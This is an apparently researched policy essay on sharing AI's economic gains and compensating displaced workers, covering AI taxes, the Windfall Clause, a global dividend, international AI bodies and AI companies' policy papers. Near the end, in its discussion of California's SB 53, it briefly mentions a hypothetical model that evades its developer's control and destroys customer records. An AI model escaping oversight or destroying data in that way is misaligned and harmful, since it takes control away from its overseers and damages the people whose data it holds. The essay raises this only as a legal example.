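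All three models assume that the government can't directly compensate people who lose out from automation. The better its unemployment benefits and wage insurance are, the weaker the case for slowing automation.

The case against rests partly on a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They showed that, under certain conditions, a government should not tax what businesses use to produce things, because it can raise the same money with less harm to the economy by taxing what people earn or buy. Suppose an AI tool would save a firm $100 and costs $95. A 10% tax raises the price to $104.50, so the firm does not buy it. The economy loses the $5 gain, and the government collects nothing. Casar's 3% tax would raise the price to about $98, and the firm would still buy the tool. The result assumes that the government can tax profits and incomes well, but profit shifting and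 untaxed capital gains make that doubtful.

Opponents also argue that investment in machines raises pay. The Cato Institute (2026) cites a review suggesting that 1% more capital per worker raises wages by about 3%. That looks far too high, since the standard textbook model gives about a third of 1%. If AI can do most of what a worker does, adding more AI could lower wages, as in the later stages of Korinek and Suh's model. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, also warns against designing taxes as if mass disruption were imminent.

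Casar wants his tax "both to slow down job loss and to fund a jobs program", but these aims conflict. To raise steady revenue, the tax would have to be low enough that very few companies stopped using AI, because it would raise little if many did. At his starting rate, replacing the customer-service employee would cost $4,635 instead of $4,500 even if her employer paid the whole tax, which would still save the company over $43,000 a year.

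Economists who disagree about AI taxes often agree that the tax system should be neutral between workers and machines, but they define neutrality differently. American companies can deduct the full cost of many machines in the year they buy them. Leddy reports that the Tax Foundation's researchers defend this for data centres and would rather tax the resulting profits. Employers also deduct wages immediately, which supports the researchers' position. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy wants less generous deductions for AI and automation because it thinks the present rules favour machines over labour. The clearest difference is payroll tax, which employers owe on wages but not on software.

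Syed and colleagues would use revenue from automation to cut taxes on human work. American wages and salaries total more than $11 trillion a year, so each percentage point off the payroll tax could cost over $100 billion. At its starting rate, Casar's tax would raise that much only if AI companies sold more than $3 trillion of services a year, so broader taxes on capital income are the more realistic way to pay for the cut.

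## Could the gains be shared between countries?

The taxes and funds proposed in Congress would share the gains from AI within the United States, but American AI can also replace workers abroad. Suppose an American bank pays a call centre in Manila $10 million a year, of which $6 million goes to its 1,000 workers. The bank then switches to an AI service from a Californian company that charges $2 million a year. The bank saves $8 million, the AI company gains $2 million in sales, and the American government can tax the profits of both. The Philippines loses $10 million in export income and the tax on the workers' wages. A Philippine tax on AI services would raise nothing from this deal, because the buyer and the seller are both American.

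The Philippines is unlikely to replace that income by building an AI industry of its own. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in early 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in a dataset of AI supercomputers and China had 15%, though the dataset covered only a fraction of the world's total. Researchers at the University of Oxford counted 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI. The location of the chips is only a rough guide to who profits, since an American company can own a data centre in the Gulf.

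The forecast gains are also uneven. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* cites an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Developing countries other than China would get $1.7 trillion of that, or about 11%. PwC made the estimate in 2017, long before ChatGPT. A more recent working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries.

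### A promise to give away extreme profits

A company could promise in advance to share its profits with the world if they ever became enormous. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a contract for doing this. The amount would depend on the company's yearly profit before tax as a share of gross world product, the combined output of all countries. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. The last column shows the brackets in dollars for a world economy of $120 trillion, roughly its present size.

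| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share given away | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | The first $120 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | The next $1.08 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | The next $10.8 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Anything more |

A company whose profit equalled 2% of gross world product, or $2.4 trillion, would owe:

(0.1% × 0) + (0.9% × 1%) + (1% × 20%) = 0.209% of gross world product

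That is about $251 billion, or roughly 10% of its profit. Divided equally among 8.2 billion people, it would come to $31 each.

O'Keefe and colleagues offered these rates as an illustration. They found no company in history whose profits would have reached the 20% bracket. In 2018 only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned enough to owe anything, while Apple's profit was about 0.06% of gross world product. Apple has since crossed the first threshold, earning about $133 billion before tax in its 2025 financial year. It would have owed 1% of the amount above that threshold, or very roughly $150 million.

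### Would a company sign?

The clause is cheap for a company that signs early. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, for which it would owe $488 billion a year. They discount future payments by 10% a year, since a company values money less the later it has to pay it. The promise would then have an expected cost of about $650 million in 2019, only about 60% more than the largest corporate donor in the United States gave in 2015. In return, signing might help the company recruit researchers and win over the public. Foreign governments might also be less inclined to seize its assets if their citizens would receive some of the profits.

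The cost rises steeply as the profits become more likely. If the same company had a 10% chance of earning them, starting in ten years, the same method would give a cost of about $170 billion. The companies with the best prospects of extreme profits therefore have the most to lose by signing now. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised this problem and called the project time-sensitive.

Delay also weakens the legal case. US company directors have a duty to shareholders, so they cannot give away unlimited sums. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signed it, not by what the company ends up paying. Directors could make a good case for a $650 million commitment on that basis, but they would find it much harder to justify one worth $170 billion.

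Competition is another obstacle. If two companies have equal prospects and only one has signed, investors will prefer the one that can keep all its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a signatory could pay in shares and then sell new investors a class of share with a prior claim on the windfall. This would help the company raise money, but it would put those investors ahead of the public.

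Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the non-profit Windfall Trust, which grew out of the idea, writes about "reviving" the clause and names no company that has signed it.

### Could anyone make it pay?

A signed clause would be a binding contract with the organisation set up to receive the money, which could sue to enforce it. O'Keefe and colleagues also anticipate several ways a company might avoid payment. The contract could count the profits of subsidiaries, so that moving money between them would not reduce what the company owed. If the company sold its AI business to a company that had not signed, the proceeds would count as profit.

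Yelizarova, however, considers the original clause "likely insufficient", because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. An AI company that spent nearly all its revenue on training the next model could dominate the world economy for years and owe nothing. Basing payments on the company's stock market value would be harder to manipulate, but the company might then owe money in a year when it made a loss. Like the Sanders and Casar taxes, a clause signed only by AI developers would miss most of the gains of companies that use AI, such as the bank.

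A company can abandon a voluntary limit, as OpenAI did. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. O'Keefe and colleagues cited the cap as a precedent, but OpenAI removed it in a 2025 restructuring and the non-profit took a stake of about a quarter of the company instead. An outside body with a contractual right to the money might have blocked the change or demanded a better price. But O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company with windfall profits would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and might be able to defeat or intimidate anyone who tried to enforce the contract.

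Another precedent shows that a voluntary offer to share profits does not guarantee that people will benefit. Union Minière, a Belgian mining company, made huge profits in the Congo from uranium for the first atomic bombs. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large payment for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits, and the Congolese had no right to claim the money themselves.

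### Why not simply tax the profits?

A tax is compulsory, and an elected government decides how to spend it. If the company with a $2.4 trillion profit paid the full American corporate tax rate of 21%, it would owe about $504 billion, twice as much as under the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation has these advantages. They do not offer the clause as a substitute for taxation, and they would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause.

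Their main argument for the clause is that a national government spends most of its revenue on its own citizens. In the call-centre example, the American government collects the extra tax and the Philippines gets none of it. National borders would also limit a windfall tax, as Francesco Fuso Nerini warns in an article summarised by the University of Oxford's Environmental Change Institute. He suggests adding voluntary contributions from AI companies and using existing international channels for development and climate finance.

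Governments have tried to divide tax revenue between countries. Under a plan negotiated at the OECD, the countries where a very large company has its customers could tax a quarter of its profit above a 10% margin. If an AI company made a profit of $40 billion on sales of $100 billion, the first $10 billion would be exempt, and those countries could tax $7.5 billion of the rest. The OECD published a draft treaty in 2023, but it has not come into force. It would do little for the Philippines in the example, because the AI company's customer, the bank, is in the United States. A country that loses export jobs to AI would need a direct transfer, or a share of a global tax that does not depend on where sales take place.

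### A dividend for everyone

O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three ways to distribute the money. A panel of experts could fund the most effective projects for human welfare, specialist teams could use AI to pursue the UN's development goals, or a trust could hold the money for every living person in equal shares. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, took up the third idea. By late 2024 it was turning the work into a separate organisation, the Windfall Trust. In *The Windfall Trust*, the institute describes a fund in which everyone born on earth would have a share, with payments going first to the most vulnerable.

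Yelizarova's global dividend builds on this plan. She considers several sources of money:

- shares in AI companies and in the businesses that supply them
- contributions from large companies that automate much of their workforce, which AI developers would require as a condition of access to their models
- national taxes on AI-driven productivity or on income from capital, with part of the revenue going to the fund

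Each way of sharing the gains depends on someone giving up money or power. Companies would have to hand over shares before anyone knew which of them would succeed. A developer that demanded contributions could lose its customers to one that did not. Governments could raise the money most reliably, through a tax, but they would have to explain to voters why some of it was going abroad.

Even a small dividend for everyone would be very expensive. One dollar a day for 8.2 billion people would cost $3 trillion a year, and a fund that paid out 4% annually would need $75 trillion to cover it. Starting with the poorest is more realistic. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and the $251 billion payment in the earlier example would give each of them about $310 a year, or 86 cents a day. This would make a big difference to someone so poor, but it would be a poor way to compensate displaced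 workers. The Manila call-centre workers, for example, would get nothing at first, because they earned too much before they lost their jobs.

The fund would also need protection from governments and from its own managers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest setting up several trusts in countries unlikely to seize their assets, with a way to cut off any that became corrupt. Beneficiaries could sue the trustees. Yelizarova wants people to have a legal right to their share. She contrasts Alaska, where politicians can reduce the oil dividend, with the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a Native American tribe whose law protects payments to its members. Members receive $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and a trust holds children's shares until they grow up. No equivalent law or court covers the whole world, which Yelizarova counts among the main challenges.

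People might also sell their shares. After the fall of the Soviet Union, the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many who needed cash sold them cheaply to brokers. Yelizarova writes that Czechoslovakia did better with a similar scheme because its economy was more stable and the government explained the vouchers to the public. But Czech voucher-holders lost money when some investment fund managers stripped assets from the companies they controlled. A dividend that people could not sell or borrow against would prevent sales like those in Russia, but it would give people less control over their wealth.

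The global dividend remains a proposal. The Windfall Trust has since broadened its work to include advising national governments. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a catalogue of policies for countries to draw on, and the organisation hopes to help write economic preparedness plans for individual countries.

### The IMF's two scenarios

The Windfall Trust also helped design and run an exercise for the IMF, which lends to governments in financial trouble and advises all 191 of its members. On 10 and 11 December 2025, the IMF held a workshop with Anton Korinek's research group at the University of Virginia. The second day was a closed exercise for about 50 IMF staff, economists and AI experts. They assumed that AI could do a wide range of mental and manual tasks by the early 2030s, and compared two futures. In the "baseline" future, regulation, public resistance and shortages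 of skills and infrastructure slow AI's spread. In the "runaway" future, companies adopt it quickly almost everywhere. They first discussed what would happen over five years if governments did not change their policies, and then what governments should do.

Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) report in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that participants expected economies at every income level to grow, but advanced ones, especially the United States, to gain the most. As robots became cheaper, companies would bring manufacturing home from poorer countries, and investment would follow. Under runaway adoption, rich countries would also need fewer migrants, which would cut off another source of income for poor families. The loss of tax revenue from wages would be most serious for countries that buy AI services without producing them.

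Some of the damage could come before any of the benefits. If investors expect AI to bring very fast growth, interest rates may rise before that growth arrives. For each percentage point that rates rise, a government with debts equal to 70% of GDP would eventually pay an extra 0.7% of GDP a year in interest. Barhoumi and colleagues add that current interest rates show little sign that investors expect such rapid growth soon.

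Participants recommended international cooperation on tax and safety standards, and welfare payments that do not depend on having had a job. They recognised that many poor countries could not afford much of this, but the note contains no plan for rich countries to send them money. The note presents its authors' views, not the IMF's, and its conclusions are the judgements of a selected group in a structured discussion. They help identify what might go wrong, but not how likely it is.

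### Sharing access instead of money

International institutions have focused on giving poorer countries access to AI and the skills to use it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlined four possible bodies, three of which would serve both economic development and safety.

| Proposed body | What it would do | Economic purpose | Safety purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
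| Commission on Frontier AI | Seek agreement among experts | Identify opportunities for development | Identify risks |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries meet them and perhaps check compliance | Remove barriers caused by conflicting national rules | Prevent misuse and accidents |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it | Reach countries that companies neglect | Reward countries that accept safety rules |
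| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together | None | Make AI safer |

The Frontier AI Collaborative combines the two purposes most directly. A country could receive advanced AI on condition that it regulated dangerous uses or gave up certain military ones. Similarly, under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power. For a government with no AI companies of its own, access could be a better reason to adopt safety rules than a warning about distant risks.

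However, a model that can find and repair weaknesses in a hospital's computers can also help someone attack them. The more widely the Collaborative distributed its best models, the harder it would be to prevent misuse. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest that it may have to exclude countries likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, although people in those countries may need the benefits just as much. The researchers also doubt that access alone would do much for development where people lack schools, infrastructure and local businesses that can use AI. None of the four bodies would replace lost wages or share tax revenue.

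The UN's scientific panel already does much of what Ho and colleagues wanted from the commission. Money for access has come more slowly, even though governments ranked capacity-building first in the consultations before the Geneva dialogue. At the New Delhi summit, António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and computing power in developing countries, with a target of $3 billion in voluntary contributions. That is less than 50 cents per person in those countries. The fund could train officials and give researchers access to computing power, but it would replace little of the lost export income.

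China has moved faster to create a new institution. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. They included Russia, Brazil, Cuba, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The organisation's stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the needs of developing countries, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The report describes no budget or payments to members.

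EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* reported that by November the organisation had 38 founding members and was still preparing to become fully operational. China was the first to ratify the agreement, on 6 November, in a vote covered by Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Later signatories included Iran and Sudan, so membership is not limited to the kind of countries with which Ho and colleagues thought it safe to share the most powerful models. The organisation will have to decide how much to share with members outside that group.

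The proposals differ greatly in how far they have got.

| Proposal | Money | Members | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | None | No known signatory | A binding contract, if a company signed |
| Global dividend | No fund to pay it | None | None |
| UN Global Fund on AI | A target of $3 billion | Open to all UN members | Contributions are voluntary |
| IMF | Can lend about $1 trillion | 191 countries | Its loans carry conditions, but the AI note binds nobody |
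| World AI Cooperation Organization | No published budget | 38 founding members | A treaty, which China has ratified |

The IMF has by far the most money, but it makes loans, and a country whose main export industry had disappeared would struggle to repay them. None of these bodies can make an AI company share its profits. The US government is best placed to do so, because so many of the leading companies are based there. It could send part of the revenue from an AI tax abroad, but the Sanders, Casar and Kelly bills would all spend the money on Americans.

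## Why are AI companies proposing economic policy?

The Sanders, Casar and Kelly bills would take money from AI companies, but some of those companies had already suggested taxes on AI. Between October 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and researchers at Google DeepMind published policy ideas for an economy in which AI does much of the work people do now. They may well believe what they wrote, but OpenAI and Anthropic are vague about what they would pay and when, and OpenAI has fought a safety bill that closely resembled some of its own proposals.

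### OpenAI's twenty ideas

OpenAI's *AI in America*, a blueprint from January 2025, described chips, data, energy and talent as "the keys to winning on AI". On 6 April 2026 the company released a very different 13-page paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", about preparing for superintelligence, which here means AI that outperforms the smartest people. OpenAI compares the reforms it wants with the New Deal of the 1930s. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarises the paper's eleven proposals for the economy and nine for managing AI's dangers.

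| Proposal | What it would do | Missing from OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | Give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth | Who pays in, how much, and who runs it |
| Tax reform | Move taxes towards capital and gains from AI | Rates |
| Adaptive safety nets | Expand cash support, training and wage insurance when disruption passes set thresholds | The indicators and the thresholds |
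| Grid expansion | Build energy infrastructure for AI through public-private partnerships | The cost to the public |
| Audits | Check a few models that threaten national security, before and after release | When audits would become compulsory |
| Incident reports | Have companies tell the authorities about failures, misuse and near misses | Deadlines and penalties |

The wealth fund would invest in AI companies and firms that use AI, so it would be broader than Sanders's fund. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, points out that OpenAI does not specify where the fund's first money would come from. OpenAI wants policymakers and AI companies to decide that together, which would give the companies a say in their own contribution.

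OpenAI could have used a figure from its chief executive, Sam Altman, who proposed in a 2021 essay that companies above a certain size hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. A company worth $500 billion would give up $12.5 billion in shares in the first year, and the public would own half of it after about 27 years. If the same company had $20 billion in AI revenue, Casar's 3% tax would cost it $600 million.

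The tax proposals are just as unspecific. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets* reports that OpenAI suggested higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and taxes related to automated labour, but gave no rates or way to collect them. Firms that kept and retrained their staff would get a tax credit modelled on the research credit.

The proposed safety net is closer to a working design. According to The Decoder, more flexible unemployment benefits, rapid cash payments and training vouchers would start automatically in a severe disruption and end once conditions stabilised. The Searchlight Institute, a think tank, welcomed the proposal in *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* because it also wants to expand programmes that help everyone who loses work, including people who can't prove that AI was the cause.

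Other ideas include benefits that stay with workers when they change jobs, and a shorter working week that would become permanent if productivity did not fall. OpenAI also wants governments to treat access to AI as essential infrastructure. That proposal and the grid expansion would help OpenAI sell more AI whatever happened to jobs.

A separate part of the paper covers dangerous systems. In it, OpenAI proposes audits, incident reports, "containment playbooks" (plans for limiting the harm from a dangerous or uncontrolled model), and an international network of AI institutes to share information about risks.

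In its announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", which is a fair reason for leaving out some details in April. The company invited comments and had received more than 400 responses by June.

### What Anthropic changed between 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) set out nine ideas, mostly from outside researchers, grouped by how badly AI might disrupt work. Anthropic said these were not necessarily its own positions. It made its own recommendations in a June 2026 framework.

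| Disruption | Ideas in October 2025 | Framework in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Training grants, tax breaks for training, fewer corporate tax loopholes, faster permits for AI infrastructure | Investment accounts, wage insurance, easier entry to licensed occupations, training grants, tax credits for retaining staff |
| Moderate | Help for workers displaced by AI, taxes on tokens or computing power | Longer unemployment benefits, payments for people without benefits, rules on the pace of displacement |
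| Severe | Public wealth funds, value-added tax, a low-rate wealth tax on businesses | Possible taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use, and possible basic income or wealth funds |

Taxes on AI use moved from the middle row to the bottom row. In October, Anthropic wrote that token and computing taxes "deserve serious study" even though they would reduce its revenue and profit. By June, it listed them only for a scenario in which unemployment exceeds historical peaks, and for which it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies." Anthropic did not formally reverse its position, since the October list was a collection of other people's ideas. But the change puts its framework far from Casar's bill, which would tax AI even with unemployment at 5% or lower.

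The October document also explains why a government might tax computing power instead of tokens. Korinek and Lockwood argue that a tax on tokens sold to people could work while people still account for most consumption. If AI systems came to use a large part of the economy's resources, such a tax would miss much of that use, and a tax on chips might be one of the few ways left to raise money.

Some of the June framework would affect Anthropic immediately. It calls for reporting requirements on AI developers, including Anthropic, and suggests that shares in AI companies could help fund the investment accounts. It also covers people who have looked for a first job without success, a group that most of the bills in Congress neglect. If unemployment reached about 10%, they could get monthly payments, with more for those who took work in fields short of staff, such as child care.

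Anthropic says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but gives no amount. The same week, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that governments might need a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. He said it could be funded by a tax on "relevant companies" or by a higher capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

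### Google DeepMind's comparison of policies

Two Google DeepMind economists took a different approach, comparing policies instead of offering a list. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluate eleven policies on four counts:

- agency and democratic empowerment
- welfare and resilience
- durability across different scenarios
- feasibility

These criteria can conflict. A generous basic income would protect a displaced translator's standard of living but would not give her any say in how AI is used. Sanders's fund would give the public votes inside AI companies but has little chance of passing soon.

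A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 policies under conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy without human labour, using an automated evaluation with multiple agents. It recommends a phased, "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, under which the government pays people whose income is low.

Suppose the government guarantees $12,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for every dollar a person earns. Someone with no earnings receives $12,000, someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000, and payments stop once earnings reach $24,000. A freelance translator whose income fell to $10,000 would get help without anyone deciding whether AI was the cause, and so would a graduate who had never found a job. Total payments would rise automatically as earnings fell, so the policy needs no separate trigger. But the customer-service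 employee would receive nothing in her new $32,000 job.

Neither work commits Google to anything. The DeepMind Institute, which published the essay, says that its pieces should not be read as Google's official view. The disclaimer probably lets the economists write more freely, but it makes the essay poor evidence of what Google would support in Congress.

### Concern, influence and advertising

AI developers see new models before the public does, and they know how customers use existing ones. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that people were increasingly handing whole tasks to Claude. If a company's researchers expect the next model to do far more office work, its executives have good reason to warn governments.

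Inside knowledge of models is less useful for predicting AI's effect on jobs. Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues disagreed widely about the economy even when they assumed the same AI progress. Gizmodo's *What happens if AI causes 25% unemployment* points out that AI companies cannot say how many jobs will disappear. Anthropic writes that it cannot confidently forecast AI's capabilities even a few years ahead. Its warnings about what models can do therefore deserve more weight than its choice of economic policies.

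A second explanation is that the companies want to influence the rules they will have to follow. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, called OpenAI "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out" in an interview for *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026). She saw this as a reason to make sure that other people finish the conversation, not to dismiss OpenAI's paper.

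Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, was harsher. He argued that changes as large as those OpenAI proposes will not happen without a great deal of political work. On that reading, he wrote, the paper is "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". If Congress is unlikely to create a national wealth fund, a company can praise the idea with little risk while opposing smaller rules that might pass. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) similarly described OpenAI's ideas as viable only if AI caused enough disruption to scramble American political coalitions. Altman told Axios that he wanted to put the ideas "into the conversation" and that some of them would be bad.

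Predictions of vast economic change can also be good advertising for an AI company, since they imply that its product is enormously valuable. In September 2026 Anthropic published three scenarios for the next four years. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI's impact is similar to the internet's in one scenario, similar to that of the internet and electricity combined in another, and without historical precedent in the third. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that economists including Ben Moll doubt that growth will be so dramatic.

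Anthropic's research includes a fairly ordinary scenario, which is some evidence that it isn't pure promotion. Talk of mass unemployment is also risky advertising, even if it impresses investors and employers. Searchlight's polling found that Americans' greatest worry about AI is losing jobs, and worried voters may demand the taxes and restrictions that companies would like to avoid.

The more optimistic forecasts also have a political use. Fortune reported that Anthropic's Jack Clark said very fast growth would bring in enough tax to give governments a capacity to help displaced workers that is "unimaginable today". If he is right, governments have less need for a special tax on AI companies now.

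### Is OpenAI's paper a "policymercial"?

In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) uses "policymercial" to mean "marketing copy dressed as policy proposals". His best example is OpenAI's section on "AI-first entrepreneurs". In it, OpenAI asks policymakers to help workers start companies in which AI handles the overheads, but states no role for state or federal government. Without the word "policymakers", the section would be a description of what OpenAI sells.

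Salvaggio also objects to how OpenAI would divide costs and gains. Governments would subsidise access to AI and the energy to run it. The paper's section on access mentions schools, libraries and underserved communities just before the paper turns to power for data centres, yet underserved communities often bear the most direct burdens of new data centres. The wealth fund would tie social programmes to the AI industry's success, so voters might come to see a rule that cut AI profits as a threat to their own income.

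His argument is weaker where he treats transformative AI as a distant fantasy that distracts from present problems. AI has improved quickly enough that it is reasonable to plan for much more capable models. A proposal can also serve OpenAI's interests and still be good policy. Faster grid connections, for example, would benefit factories and households as well as data centres.

Gardels, who edits the magazine *Noema*, gives the best reply to criticism like Salvaggio's. He accepts that people should suspect technology companies of serving themselves, but says OpenAI filled a gap left by politicians and offered something more comprehensive than they had. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, agreed in Goldman's article that OpenAI deserved credit for putting the problem on paper, but said she had heard the same ideas in the Senate's AI forums in 2023. She thought they still lacked a way to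 be carried out.

Since Gardels wrote in April, the Sanders, Casar, Kelly and Wyden bills have filled some of the gap by specifying rates, eligible workers and agencies to run the programmes. OpenAI's paper may have helped to start that debate, but the bills are now more useful for finding out what a policy would cost.

### What the companies have done

OpenAI's record on safety law fits the second explanation, a wish to influence the rules. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits of frontier models, incident reports and safety protocols before release. The bill also planned a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Salvaggio writes that OpenAI opposed the bill and lobbied Governor Newsom to veto it, which he did. The 2026 paper also proposes audits, incident reports and wider access to AI. Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may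 have agreed with the bill's aims but disliked the details or thought a state was the wrong government to pursue them.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a campaign group, has accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine SB 53, the narrower California law that followed. He also alleges that the company used its court case against Elon Musk as a pretext to target critics, including Encode. Calvin has a stake in that dispute, but he told Goldman that the 2026 paper was a real improvement on the company's earlier ones and praised its ideas on audits and incident reporting.

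The campaign spending is harder to reconcile with the paper. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has been the largest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that promotes policies friendly to the AI industry. Goldman describes Chris Lehane, who heads the OpenAI global affairs team that wrote the paper, as a force behind the group. Leading the Future campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law, who has proposed an "AI dividend" much like the automatic support in OpenAI's paper. The group opposed him over safety regulation, and the donations came from Brockman, not the company. Even so, two of OpenAI's most senior executives helped a campaign against a politician who wanted several policies that OpenAI says it wants.

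OpenAI has also fallen short on safety work that needed no new law. Salvaggio recalls that it promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI, but gave the team 1% to 2%, on ageing hardware, before dissolving it in 2024. He reads the paper's call for more public safety institutes as a request that taxpayers fund work the company neglected.

Anthropic resisted the Pentagon over the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which Gardels cites as a reason not to dismiss everything AI companies say. The dispute is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put a principle ahead of a customer even when doing so hurts the company, but it concerned military use rather than wages or taxes.

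The money committed to economic policy so far is for research. Anthropic pledged $10 million in 2025, and *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) reports an initial $200 million to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy. That is a large research budget, but less than a company with $10 billion in AI revenue would owe in one year under Casar's tax. OpenAI offered grants of up to $100,000, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models. In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* announced grants for 14 independent projects, which would total $1.4 million in cash if each received the full $100,000.

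A company that taxed itself would give its rivals an advantage, so small voluntary payments do not prove bad faith. Anthropic similarly argues that rules on the pace of job displacement must apply to every firm. But this defence does not apply to a tax that all large AI companies would have to pay. OpenAI and Anthropic published their main papers before Sanders, Casar and Kelly introduced their bills, so the papers do not address them. Supporting Casar's 3% rate, or naming another rate they would accept, would commit the companies to far more than either paper does.

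## Should the same laws and institutions cover safety and economic harm?

OpenAI put model audits and a public wealth fund in the same policy paper, but existing laws on frontier AI deal almost entirely with safety. California and New York define the harm they want to prevent too narrowly to include job losses of any size, while European law is vague enough that it might cover very large ones. Governments could widen these laws to cover economic harm, put one agency in charge of both, or keep separate agencies and require them to share information.

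### A million lost jobs under existing law

Suppose a developer releases a model that is very good at customer service, bookkeeping and routine legal work. The model does what its users ask and doesn't help criminals. Within a year, employers that use it cut a million jobs, which the developer's economists had predicted before the release.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk" from their models. Under the text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk has to meet three conditions:

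- It could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
- The harm would come from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

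The job cuts meet none of the law's conditions. At $45,000 a job, workers would lose $45 billion a year, but future wages are probably not property. The law also excludes falls in the value of shares, so a pension fund's losses on its investment in a bankrupt call-centre company would not count. Thousands of employers made separate decisions, so there was no single incident, and the model did none of the things the law lists.

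California's SB 53 would require the developer to publish the model's intended uses, which might include customer service. The developer would not have to estimate the effect on jobs or show anyone its economists' prediction of that effect. The law protects safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but it would not protect someone who reported the prediction. If the same model instead escaped the developer's control and destroyed $1.1 billion worth of customer records, the developer would have 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office.

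New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same definition, including the exclusion for shares. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The developer would have to report the destroyed records within 72 hours but would not have to report the lost jobs. In July 2026, Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also requires yearly independent audits from 2028. Auditors who check a developer's safety practices would probably have no reason to look at employment.

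The European Union's AI Act is harder to apply. It requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". This risk must be specific to those models' capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The harm must also be able to spread widely through the businesses that build on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

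If the million jobs were in the EU, they would be about 0.5% of employment there, and a lawyer could reasonably argue that losing them in a year harmed society as a whole. One of the Act's recitals lists economic harm among the harms AI can cause (Council of the EU, 2024). But recitals only help to interpret a law and do not create duties. The developer could also reply that older, cheaper models would have replaced the same workers, so the risk was not specific to the most advanced ones.

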